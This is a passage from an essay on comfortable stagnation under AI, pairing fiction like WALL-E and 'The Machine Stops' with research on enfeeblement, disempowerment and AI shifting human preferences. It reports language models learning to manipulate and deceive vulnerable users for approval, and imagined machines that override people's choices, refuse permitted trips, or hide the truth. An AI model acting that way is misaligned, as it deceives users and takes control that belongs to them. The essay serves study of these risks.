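The captain takes the passengers to Earth without asking them, just as Auto kept them in space without asking them, and the film does not address this flaw in his solution. Most seem pleased when they arrive, but a passenger who had understood the choice and preferred to stay on the ship would have had no more say under the captain than under Auto.

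## How writers on AI have used these stories

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has spent years on the design of machines that would let people switch them off, as the captain of the Axiom needed to do with the ship's autopilot in WALL-E. Russell still worries about the kind of future described in "The Machine Stops".

### Russell on enfeeblement

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that AI developers make a basic mistake when they build machines to pursue a fixed objective. People can't write down everything they care about, so a very capable machine with an incomplete objective could do great harm and resist correction. He proposes that machines pursue human preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their attempt to do so shows that it is doing something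 they don't want.

He then supposes that researchers have solved all the technical problems. Even then, he thinks people might become "lotus eaters", like the sailors in the *Odyssey* who taste a fruit and no longer want to go home. They would grow feebler as machines took over the management of civilisation, which he says is the future Forster imagined.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell says that people do not, in the long run, want to be enfeebled. A well-designed machine would take this into account and sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually refuse to tie a child's shoelaces. But exertion is tiring, and people might build machines that are a little too helpful. Russell doesn't think a machine that served all of people's preferences would make them stagnate, but he is afraid they will choose one that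 serves only their present preferences.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell explains how people could end up in comfortable stagnation even if each of them chose sensibly. Someone gains little by studying medicine for ten years if a machine already knows more than she ever will. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody will be able to check what the machines are doing. Russell compares the result to an endless cruise on a ship run by machines, as in *WALL-E*.

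He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning what they need to keep civilisation going, and he expects the habit to be hard to restart once it has no practical purpose. This is a weaker kind of Lock-in than Sledge's, because people could reopen the schools if they saw any point in it.

In discussing stagnation, Russell mentions children who grew up alone in the wild. They don't speak, let alone wonder about physics, so he concludes that scientific curiosity comes from culture. However, these children show the effects of neglect. They had no language or company, and a child in a comfortable future could have plenty of both.

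He argues more convincingly that schools give grades and committees give Nobel Prizes mostly because societies need competent people, and that these customs might decay quickly once that need disappears. Chess players still compete for titles that have no practical use, but they live in a society that rewards competence almost everywhere else.

Russell blames human short-sightedness, so he looks to culture and education for the remedy. In *Human Compatible* he proposes a movement to make people value autonomy and ability over self-indulgence, which he compares to the military ethos of ancient Sparta. He admits that this would mean engineering people's preferences worldwide, possibly with help from superintelligent machines.

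That is uncomfortably close to what Mond's officials do, although they train people to want less than they could achieve, while Russell would encourage people to want more. Someone who would rather spend her life at the beach could still ask what gives him the right to change what she wants. Wells's samurai seem a better model, because they volunteer for their hardships. The psychotherapist Mark Vernon, reviewing the book for the Church Times, complains instead that Russell wants people to become "good at being human" but gives little sense of what that would involve.

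### Stagnation as a catastrophe

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika list enfeeblement among the risks of AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), and they too illustrate it with *WALL-E*. They put more of the blame on competition. Organisations hand over work to AI to keep up with their rivals, displaced workers find it hard to return, and people have less and less reason to learn anything. If they are right, Russell's cultural movement would not be enough, because a firm that kept its human staff on principle might go bankrupt. Competition explains why people would lose their jobs and skills, but not why anyone would then keep them in comfort.

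Philosophers who study existential risk have classed comfortable stagnation with extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. That is roughly the point where humanity has nearly all the productive power and control over nature it could ever have.

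Mond's London fits this definition because he bans the research that would bring it to technological maturity. A world run by a superintelligence probably doesn't fit, since the machine could keep inventing things long after people had stopped. It would belong in another of Bostrom's categories, "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.

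In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes a "desired dystopia", a permanently bad world that its people want. His examples include a world that never recognises some serious injustice, and one where people replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing. Neither involves idleness or comfort, but the category would fit the crowd in Nietzsche's market place, who ask Zarathustra to make them into last human beings.

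Both philosophers measure the damage against what humanity could have become, so they assume Loss rather than argue for it by examining contented lives. They also require Lock-in for an existential catastrophe. Seven centuries aboard the Axiom would not qualify for either of them, because the passengers go home and start again.

### A model of shrinking choices

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) object to the common view among AI researchers that a system is safe if it does what people intend, because an AI can also change what people intend. They define agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from, now and in the future, and being able to achieve them. They argue that a helpful and truthful AI could reduce people's agency without seeking power for itself.

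In their first simulation, a person chooses at random among four actions 10,000 times. One action always pays 1 point. The others pay 4 points 25% of the time, 10 points 10% of the time, and 100 points 1% of the time, so all four average 1 point. An AI watches and keeps a running estimate of each action's value. It should value them equally, but luck distorts its estimates. On average, it ranked the 10-point action first 31% of the time and the 100-point action first only 18% of the time.

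These favourites have no effect while the AI only observes. In a second simulation, Mitelut and colleagues start without an AI and let the value the person places on each action drift at random. All four actions remain in use. They then add an AI that recommends whichever action it estimates the person values most, and they assume that its influence makes the person value that action slightly more. This increase is only 1/200 as large as the random drift, yet one action eventually displaces the others.

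A rough calculation shows why such a small nudge can matter. Suppose the drift moves a value up or down by one unit at each step. Most movements cancel out, so after 10,000 steps the value will typically be about 100 units from where it started. A nudge of 1/200 of a unit in one direction at each step adds up to 50 units over the same period. After 40,000 steps the nudges add up to 200 units, equal to the typical drift, and from then on their total is larger.

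Mitelut and colleagues also tried an AI that knew only the person's original values. It narrowed the person's choices too, but less severely. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option kept the choices much more varied.

The simulation shows how Stagnation could happen if people's wants shrink without anyone intending it, much as they do among Nietzsche's last human beings. But it depends on the assumption that recommendations change what people value and that nothing reliably changes it back. Real people get bored, and a man who has eaten the same curry every night for a month may want anything else, whatever his phone recommends.

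It is also debatable whether the simulated person has lost any options. The other three actions are still available, and the person receives more reward than without the AI. This looks more like a habit than a constraint, although a habit can be a problem if the person forgets the alternatives.

Mitelut and colleagues would protect agency by having an AI score each action on both how well it serves a person's intention and how it affects that person's future goals. They don't want a large gain in one goal to justify the complete loss of others, so they apply a penalty multiplier to the remaining value of any goal that has declined.

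As written, the formula fails in the case it was designed for. Suppose someone has three goals worth 5 points each, and an action raises one of them to 20 and destroys the other two. The destroyed goals are worth zero, and zero multiplied by any penalty is still zero, so the action scores 20 and beats leaving things alone, which scores 15. If the formula subtracted the 10 points lost, the action would score only 10.

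They also illustrate their worry with a mouse on a grid whose squares hold food, company, danger and something unknown. A superintelligent AI whose goal is for the mouse to do well removes the dangerous square, but it also removes others, until there is little left beyond what the mouse needs to survive. This is only a sketch of what such an AI might do, but it closely resembles what the humanoids do to the planet Sledge toured.

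### People who are governed for their own good

Some writers name *WALL-E* when the future they describe is closer to "With Folded Hands". Viganò and Sempreboni (2018), in *Gnirut*, sketch an episode for the television series *Black Mirror* in which an eight-year-old wants to be a pilot. The adults explain that the law forbids it because pilots can fall ill or make mistakes. For everyone's protection, "They" have barred people from flying planes, performing surgery and working in the courts. Viganò and Sempreboni ask whether people would end up fat and lazy, though possibly happy, like the humans in *WALL-E*. But the child is more like Underhill in "With Folded Hands", who knows what he wants and isn't allowed to have it, than like the Axiom's passengers, who have no ambitions for a law to frustrate.

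Their answer also goes against Stagnation. They think that people have an insatiable curiosity and can't bear monotony. The child might lie its way into the pilot academy by passing as an AI, in a reversed version of Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as human. ("Gnirut" is "Turing" spelled backwards.)

Krook (2025) is more pessimistic in *When Autonomy Breaks*. He imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. People hand over more and more decisions to it because they get worse results when they decide for themselves. They then lose the ability to decide well, which gives them another reason to hand decisions over.

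Krook acknowledges that the early stages can be good for people. He cites a comparison of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. But he then imagines a car that does everything it can to prevent harm, and so might refuse to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. Krook compares the people in this future to the passengers in *WALL-E*, but the car reasons like the humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands".

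Krook claims that no reward can make up for losing one's autonomy, by which he means the capacity to direct one's life. He defends this with the example of the "happy slave". Slave-owners in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy.

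Douglass was saying that the slaves were not contented. His reply is a good reason to distrust slave-owners, but it doesn't show that a contented life without freedom is bad. If Krook were right that nobody without freedom can be truly happy, comfortable stagnation under his AI would be impossible, and even a hedonist would object to living under it. The difficult case for Loss is someone who really is happy without freedom, which the example doesn't cover.

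Krook also compares life under such an AI to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers unable to manage them. The singer Britney Spears, who was under one from 2008 to 2021, told the judge, "I just want my life back." Her father controlled her money, her schedule and whether she could marry, while she continued to tour the world.

Spears's case shows how bad it can feel when someone else decides everything. But she hated the arrangement, and many people doubted that it was in her interests, so she is a poor stand-in for people made content by a wise and benevolent machine. She also got out because a judge could release her, whereas the judges in Two Rivers already have humanoid assistants.

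A person who follows good advice, such as a patient taking prescribed pills, is still directing her own life if she can ignore the advice tomorrow. Krook's argument therefore depends on his assumption that institutions will come to resist human decisions. That could happen without malice. If insurers refused to cover human drivers, for instance, people would lose the choice to drive and would find it hard to get back, even if they still knew how.

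### Comfort that nobody guarantees

In a 2019 survey of about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction on AI, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal paired common hopes with fears. The hope for ease, a life free of work, goes with the fear of obsolescence. The hope for gratification, in which AI fulfils people's desires, goes with alienation, the fear that people will no longer need one another. Cave and Dihal thought that people's hope or fear depended a good deal on whether they felt in control.

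The passengers in *WALL-E* have both ease and obsolescence. Vashti has both gratification and alienation, because the Machine brings her nearly everything she asks for but she can't bear to be touched. In both stories the hope and the fear come true together, and people live in comfort though nobody needs them.

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper, gives reasons to doubt that they would. It argues that institutions look after people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to treat people well weakens. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say. The companies that earn those profits can spend them to influence policy and public opinion, which helps them earn more.

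Oil states offer a rough comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing people's work. Kuwait's government has given its citizens free health care and secure public jobs. In Equatorial Guinea, a small elite took much of the oil money and most people stayed poor. So people can live comfortably when the state doesn't need their labour, but only if whoever controls the money is willing to pay for it.

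Gradual disempowerment is therefore mainly an objection to Supply. Krook says his argument differs because his AI does act in people's interests. *WALL-E* relies on a similar assumption, since the company's machines keep feeding passengers who produce nothing. An AI built to satisfy people's preferences might do that, but competition between firms or governments does not guarantee that such an AI would be in charge.

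### Whether pampered humans are a distraction

People who fear extinction or dispossession may think that Forster and *WALL-E* draw attention to the wrong danger, since people can stagnate in comfort only if they survive and have enough to eat. The film might even make AI seem safer than it is. A viewer who thinks the worst outcome is a long cruise followed by a quick recovery on Earth may feel that the risk is worth taking.

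Russell now puts more emphasis on extinction. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Nathan Gardels summarises a 2026 podcast interview in which Russell discusses a point after which people no longer have a say in what AI systems do. Russell says most of the people he talks to think that point will come before the control problem can be solved.

Russell still uses comfort as an explanation, however. When Gardels asks whether any other species has willingly put its own existence at risk, Russell cites a sloth that seems to have become addicted to a Valium-like substance in its food and can't be bothered to breed. He compares this to drug addiction, in which people sacrifice a long-term interest for a short-term reward. His use of comfort differs from Forster's because the pleasure doesn't last. The pleasure stops the species from saving itself.

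The sloth is not strong evidence. Russell is probably thinking of the pygmy three-toed sloth, which lives only on one small island off Panama. Such a small range would be enough to endanger it, regardless of what is in the leaves it eats.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* answers the charge of distraction by dividing the problem into two phases. Humanity loses if it fails in the first, and success only leads to the second, in which AI is better than people at essentially everything, by a growing margin, and people must somehow keep effective control. The alternative is to accept that they will lose control and try to make sure the result is still good, which the post describes as possible but extremely hard.

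The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that both phases deserve equal effort now. If there is a 50% chance that humanity fails in the first phase, there is a 50% chance that work that only prevents comfortable stagnation will be wasted, which is a reason to do less of it but not to stop. Stagnation would also presumably be slow, so people might have years to notice it and change course.

Noticing would help only if people could still correct the machines, which Sledge couldn't. Keeping AI systems correctable would help against a hostile machine or an overprotective one, but not against one that obeys people whenever they ask for a little more help, which was Russell's original worry.

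## What a machine built to satisfy preferences would do

A machine that grants every request for help is only one kind of preference-satisfying AI. People also want things for later in life, such as a skill or a lasting marriage, and granting today's requests can get in the way of those. The Supply step says that the machine gives people what they now want, but its designers would have to tell it which wants to serve. They could give it any of these aims:

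- The whole-life aim: satisfy the preferences people have now about how their whole lives should go.
- The final-wants aim: satisfy whatever preferences people hold at the end.
- The comfort aim: make people as comfortable as possible today.

The choice of aim for the machine matters to people who want something difficult, but someone who wanted only an easy life would hardly notice the difference.

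### A woman who wants to play the violin

Suppose a woman values playing the violin well at 10 and a life of ease at 3. The machine can teach her, or it can keep her at ease until she no longer wants to play. Teaching has a 0.6 probability of success, and her effort subtracts 2 whether or not it succeeds. Judged by her current preferences, teaching scores 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4, and ease scores 3.

Once the wish has faded, she wants only ease. If ease then matters to her as much as the violin once did, a life of ease scores 10 by her final wants. Lessons score 4, assuming they don't change what she wants. A machine with the comfort aim counts only today's values, which are 3 for ease and -2 for lessons.

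| Aim | Teaching her | Leaving her at ease | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-life | 4 | 3 | Teaches her |
| Final-wants | 4 | 10 | Leaves her at ease |
| Comfort | −2 | 3 | Leaves her at ease |

So a machine can give a person what she now wants without making her stagnate. But a slightly lower value on playing would reverse the result. If she values playing at 8 instead of 10, teaching scores 0.6 × 8 − 2 = 2.8, less than leaving her at ease scores, so even a machine with the whole-life aim leaves her at ease. The two options score the same when she values playing at about 8.3. A critic who thinks she should have lessons anyway needs a reason other than her present wants, which brings back the dispute over Loss.

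A superintelligence would probably be a better teacher. If it could raise the chance of success to 0.9, teaching would score 5.2 even for the woman who values playing at 8. But it could presumably make an easy life more enjoyable too, and if she came to value ease at 6, ease would again score higher.

The 10 for ease at the end is the most doubtful number. If ease still rates only 3 for her after the other wish has gone, a machine with the final-wants aim would teach her. If its designers had instead told it to maximise the share of her wants that it satisfies, it would leave her at ease, because satisfying her one remaining want would score 100%. Nietzsche's last human beings also do well by this measure.

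The example also leaves out any preferences the woman has about her own preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that researchers should study these "meta-preferences", along with people's preferences about how their preferences change. The woman might hate the thought of no longer caring about music. If she counts that as a loss of 2, the life of ease scores only 1 by her present preferences, and the machine should teach her even if she values playing at 8.

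### What the machines in the stories aim at

Huxley's World State comes closest to the aim of satisfying the wants people end up with, since its officials make sure people want what they get. But the officials start conditioning people as embryos, which have no preferences to satisfy, and Mond's purpose is stability. Williamson's humanoids override what Underhill wants, then operate on anyone who still minds.

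Forster's Machine has roughly the comfort aim, since it serves Vashti's immediate requests without considering where her life is going. Auto, the Axiom's autopilot, has none of these aims because it is following an old order.

The crowd in Nietzsche's market place is the only clear case of people who currently want stagnation itself. If a machine with the whole-life aim took them at their word, it would turn them into last human beings. It ought to check first, since they have heard only a short, hostile description from a preacher they were laughing at. But some of them might still want it after learning more. For those people, Supply would lead to comfortable stagnation without any malfunction or deceit.

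This is a serious possibility, but Nietzsche's book contains no machine. The stories that do contain one are mostly about machines with other aims.

### When the machine can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, offers a general way to think about the violinist's problem. It begins with a Markov decision process, a standard description of an AI's task. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, the state changes, and a fixed rule awards points. The AI tries to collect as many points as it can over a certain number of steps, called its horizon.

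In their version, the points also depend on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. The same event can therefore earn different numbers of points, and someone has to decide which θ to use when scoring it.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. If the AI scores every step by what Bob wants at that step, the total is positive by the third step. The original Bob would want the AI never to expose him and the converted Bob would want it always to, so no way of behaving is best by both standards.

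Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might choose, and find a cost in each.

| Objective | Whose wants score each step | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | The AI gains by changing wants early to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI can ignore every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI holds people to old wants, even if they come to hate the result |
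| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those wants, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, with a ban on altering how wants develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The AI is less capable and can still manipulate people within one step |
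| Privileged reward | One set that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often the only acceptable action is none |

Initial reward is close to the whole-life aim, which did best in the violin example. Carroll and colleagues show its drawback with a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. An AI that follows his initial wants pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him even after he finds that he hates it. Such an AI could likewise keep the violinist practising for years after she would rather be gardening.

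The same objective is worse for people who already want very little. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one and bring him back if he drifts away. If such an AI on the Axiom had learned what the captain wanted before he saw the plant, it would have had a reason to talk him out of his curiosity. A machine that faithfully serves present preferences can therefore produce Lock-in if the stagnation has already happened.

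ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious objective. The AI may act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. If several courses of action pass this test, it chooses one that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another. This protects Bob, because his original self vetoes the conspiracy theories. But the violinist could become a woman who wants only ease and sees lessons as wasted effort. That possible self's veto would stop the machine from teaching, even though the violinist wants to learn and may never become her.

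Designers might try to avoid these problems by limiting how far ahead the AI plans. Carroll and colleagues study real-time reward in a simple case where a person has two possible sets of wants and can't return to the first after switching to the second. They prove that an AI with a long enough horizon will change the person if the changed person would score higher on average than the original ever could. A short horizon removes that incentive but creates others. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, so only an AI that ignores the future would choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

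In these toy examples, the AI knows exactly what people want and how its actions will affect them. They prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues also note that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks good. Suppose Bob dreads a course of therapy but is later grateful for it. The scores could be the same, but most people would want the AI to encourage him, so the mathematics alone can't distinguish manipulation from help. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

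Real changes of mind are just as hard to identify. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral preferences shifted over time and finds that some of the shifts may reflect genuine rethinking, which an AI ought to follow. A record of choices doesn't show which shifts those are, so the AI would also need to know people's reasons.

Some evidence suggests that people's wants change less often than Bob's. For *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people what they had written roughly 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and a view about chatbots matters much less than a plan for one's life.

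*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that designers who measure only whether a system satisfies expressed preferences can't tell a system that respects people from one that has shaped their wants to suit itself. Designers could limit how far a system may shift those wants, as Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew did in their simulation. This would help Bob, but it might not help the violinist, whose wish could fade slowly just because nobody taught her.

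### Whether preferences are the right target

IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, observes that most widely used AI systems are built on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reasons and values, such as beauty or honesty, from which people construct it. For example, a machine given a woman's preference for the violin over television, but not her reasons, can't predict whether she would be just as happy with a piano.

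Preferences are also hard to read from behaviour. AI researchers often assume that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more. In the standard formula, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the value of the option to the person and β is how reliably she chooses what she values. Suppose the violinist practises one evening in five and watches television on the other four. With β at 1, the machine infers that television is worth about 1.4 units more to her than practice, because she chooses it four times as often and exp(1.4) is about 4. But she may value practice far more and be tired after work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models that allow for people's limited time and mental energy, and that give more weight to choices made after longer thought.

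Some options may have no ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must choose between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. This is close to the choice Mond offers John. A machine that has to assign each option a number will rank them anyway, and may steer people towards the option with the higher number before they have decided.

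An assistant that earns points for fulfilling requests also has an incentive to persuade people to make easier ones. It might suggest that the violinist listen to a recording instead. Such a machine would grant all her requests while gradually leading her to ask for less.

Defenders of preferences can reply that these objections apply mainly to crude ways of measuring what people want. A machine could serve the wants people would have if they were better informed and had thought for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It helps when a person has misjudged her odds of learning the violin. But if she drifts into other interests or decides to live differently, her new wants aren't necessarily better or worse informed than her old ones.

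*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) agrees that data about choices can mislead. If someone goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, she may have had no preference and just had to pick one. The paper still expects preference-based methods to remain important, partly because there is so much data about behaviour. That is a good prediction about what companies will do, but it doesn't show that the methods are adequate. A better defence is that designers can learn which of two answers people prefer, and keep revising the system, without first working out what an ideal life would be. This seems sensible for a chatbot, but less reassuring for a superintelligence that could influence all the later comparisons.

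Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want AI systems to follow norms that suit their roles, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these norms. This works well for the violinist, because a good teacher doesn't give up when a pupil yawns or force her to continue for life. But the citizens of the World State would probably agree that a good assistant hands out soma. Adaptive preferences can distort a negotiation as easily as they distort an individual's choices, so it would matter a great deal who wrote the norms and when.

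*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) extends the criticism, arguing that AI researchers adopted, without considering alternatives, the economists' idea that behaviour reveals values. It also reports Arvan's more radical view that reliably aligning language models with human values is provably impossible. If Arvan were right, role-based norms would fail too, and so would every aim in the violin example.

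### What people approve of when they talk to a machine

Companies already train chatbots partly on human ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users to win their approval. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often real people would be deceived.

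In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation rarely shows these things directly, so the team mostly measured the potential for them.

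The study covered 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable one rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

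Severe cases were rare. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study, gives the rates for each kind, which the summary rounds as follows:

- distorted beliefs about reality: about 1 in 1,300 conversations
- distorted value judgements: about 1 in 2,100
- distorted actions: about 1 in 6,000

At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Counting moderate cases as well, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some disempowering potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, asking each time what to say. Others couldn't decide without Claude whether to shower or eat first.

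Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Nobody asked users to rate their conversations again later, so the nearest evidence comes from conversations that contained signs of actual harm. When users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, they gave a thumbs-up much less often than average, and many expressed regret. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then felt "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still gave better ratings than average, and most went on believing it.

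Regret can therefore correct only the mistakes that people come to recognize. A machine that aims to satisfy people's final wants might learn to stop writing love letters that people are ashamed of, but it would have no reason to stop telling a man that he is a prophet if he died believing it.

Selecting for approval doesn't always make a system worse, however. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will prefer. They had Claude generate 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. Claude then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model chose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it. They had trained the model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may be why it didn't increase the rate of disempowering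 answers, but it didn't reduce the rate either.

The study provides little evidence about whether comfort makes people stagnate. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to live by her values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't count. Many of the users they worried about were also in distress, unlike the comfortable passengers on the Axiom in WALL-E.

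The high ratings might even reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. If so, some users resemble the crowd in the market place, and a machine that served their present preferences about their whole lives would go on deciding for them. If users would later regret letting it decide, the same machine should start handing decisions back. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell which users would have regrets. Researchers would have to ask the same people again after months of following the machine's advice, and ask a similar group who had gone without it.

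## How far the verdict depends on the details of the stories

Dennett tested thought experiments by changing their details to see whether the judgement stayed the same. The five main works contain several details that could make almost any life look horrible, comfortable or not.

### Seven features that push readers towards horror

| Feature | *Zarathustra* | *Brave New World* | "The Machine Stops" | "With Folded Hands" | *WALL-E* |
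|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured wants | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Caste | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hidden truth | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| No exit | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A machine that fails | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ugly or identical inhabitants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A rebel as guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are matters of degree. Forster's lecturers teach people to be ashamed of first-hand experience, and the Axiom's robots teach infants to love a company, but Huxley's nurses train the Deltas far more thoroughly. Hardly anyone in Forster's cells knows that people live on the surface, although nobody in the story clearly plans to keep it secret. Mond lets a few misfits leave. Williamson's patients still look like themselves, apart from the silly grin.

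Nietzsche's portrait of the Last Man has only two of the features, and the crowd that hears it asks to live that way. Nietzsche invented the crowd, so its answer isn't evidence of what readers would want. But a reader could plausibly want the same life, while it is hard to imagine anyone volunteering to be an Epsilon in *Brave New World*.

Some of these features may deserve the reaction they get. Being unable to leave might make people's lives worse, but having no hair shouldn't. So removing a feature can show that readers were reacting to something irrelevant, or that they had a good objection to something other than comfort.

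Suppose Huxley had dropped the rebels and told Brave New World through Lenina's friend Fanny. She likes her job, goes out most evenings and gives her friends sensible advice. The technicians still keep embryos short of oxygen, but Fanny never thinks about it, so readers might not either. Rebels are useful because they point out wrongs that contented people don't mention. They can also mislead readers by making it seem that any sane person would feel as they do.

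The characters' looks are easier to dismiss. If the Axiom's passengers were fit, they would still have no projects, and Auto would still be deceiving them. Wells's Eloi are pretty, but they lose interest in everything so quickly that they disappoint the Time Traveller even before he learns that the Morlocks eat them. The ninety-six identical workers in Brave New World may unsettle readers, but looking alike does ordinary twins no harm.

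If Forster's Machine never broke down, the remaining complaint would be Vashti's unhappiness, which a better machine might put right.

The other features involve real wrongs. If the Hatchery gave every embryo enough oxygen, and Mond built the labour-saving machines he has shelved, nobody could object that the state damages some people to serve the rest. It would still use sleep-teaching, soma and censorship. If it then stopped the sleep-teaching and no longer conditioned children to hate books and flowers, adults who chose London's pleasures would be choosing for themselves, as in the society that Kass fears. If Mond also released the banned books, they could read Shakespeare before choosing. Finally, he could let anyone who wanted to leave move to the islands.

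After all these changes, healthy, equal and well-informed adults live at leisure among reliable machines. They are kind to one another and free to leave, but they learn little and attempt nothing hard. A critic can still fairly object that they could have done more with their lives, but that objection is much milder than horror. People say much the same about a retired couple who garden, play cards and haven't learned anything new for ten years, and hardly anyone calls the couple's life a dystopia.

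But the couple had decades of work, and perhaps children, before they retired. A reader who doesn't pity them might still worry about a six-year-old girl who will live like that from the start. She didn't choose it, and the boat to the islands will be of little use to her unless somebody tells her what is there and teaches her enough to live there. Being free to leave protects adults who arrived from somewhere else much better than it protects their grandchildren.

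The order of the changes matters too. A daily boat makes little difference while the nurseries are still running, because hardly anyone wants to board it. If Mond closed the nurseries but kept the boats in harbour, London would fill with people who wanted to leave but couldn't. Seven features, each present or absent, give 2⁷ = 128 possible stories, and these writers told five of them.

### The alternative that Huxley left out

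In the 1946 foreword, Huxley called it his novel's worst fault that John can choose only between an insane life in London and a village life that is "hardly less queer and abnormal". When he wrote the book, he had found it amusing, and quite possibly true, that people have free will in order to choose between insanity and lunacy. He also admitted that, for dramatic effect, he had let John talk more rationally than John's upbringing would allow.

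Huxley said that if he were to rewrite Brave New World, he would add a community of exiles from the World State, living inside the Reservation. Their economy would be decentralised, on the lines of Henry George, an American who wanted to tax land instead of work. Their politics would follow Peter Kropotkin, a Russian anarchist who believed people could cooperate without a state. They would adapt science to people rather than people to science, and put happiness second to what Huxley called man's Final End, a direct knowledge of the divine. John would get to know them before he saw London.

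This would spoil Mond's best line, because if John had already lived among sane and reasonably healthy people, he could have turned down both soma and typhoid. But Huxley builds a value judgment into the new option too, by ranking knowledge of the Godhead above happiness. Readers who don't believe in a Godhead have no reason to accept that ranking, and Huxley doesn't give them one in the foreword.

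The literary scholar John Farrell argues in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness* (2023) that the novel's deadlock between John and Mond does more justice to the issues than any practical solution would have. He thinks Huxley was himself caught in the dilemma between "administered happiness and human dignity". Huxley despised mass entertainment, but he also distrusted democracy. In essays of the same period he favoured eugenics and thought rule by an elite might be necessary to save civilisation. In one essay he suggested that some experiences are precious only because few people can have them, so an egalitarian state would need secret societies, or even witches' covens, to let everyone belong to a superior minority.

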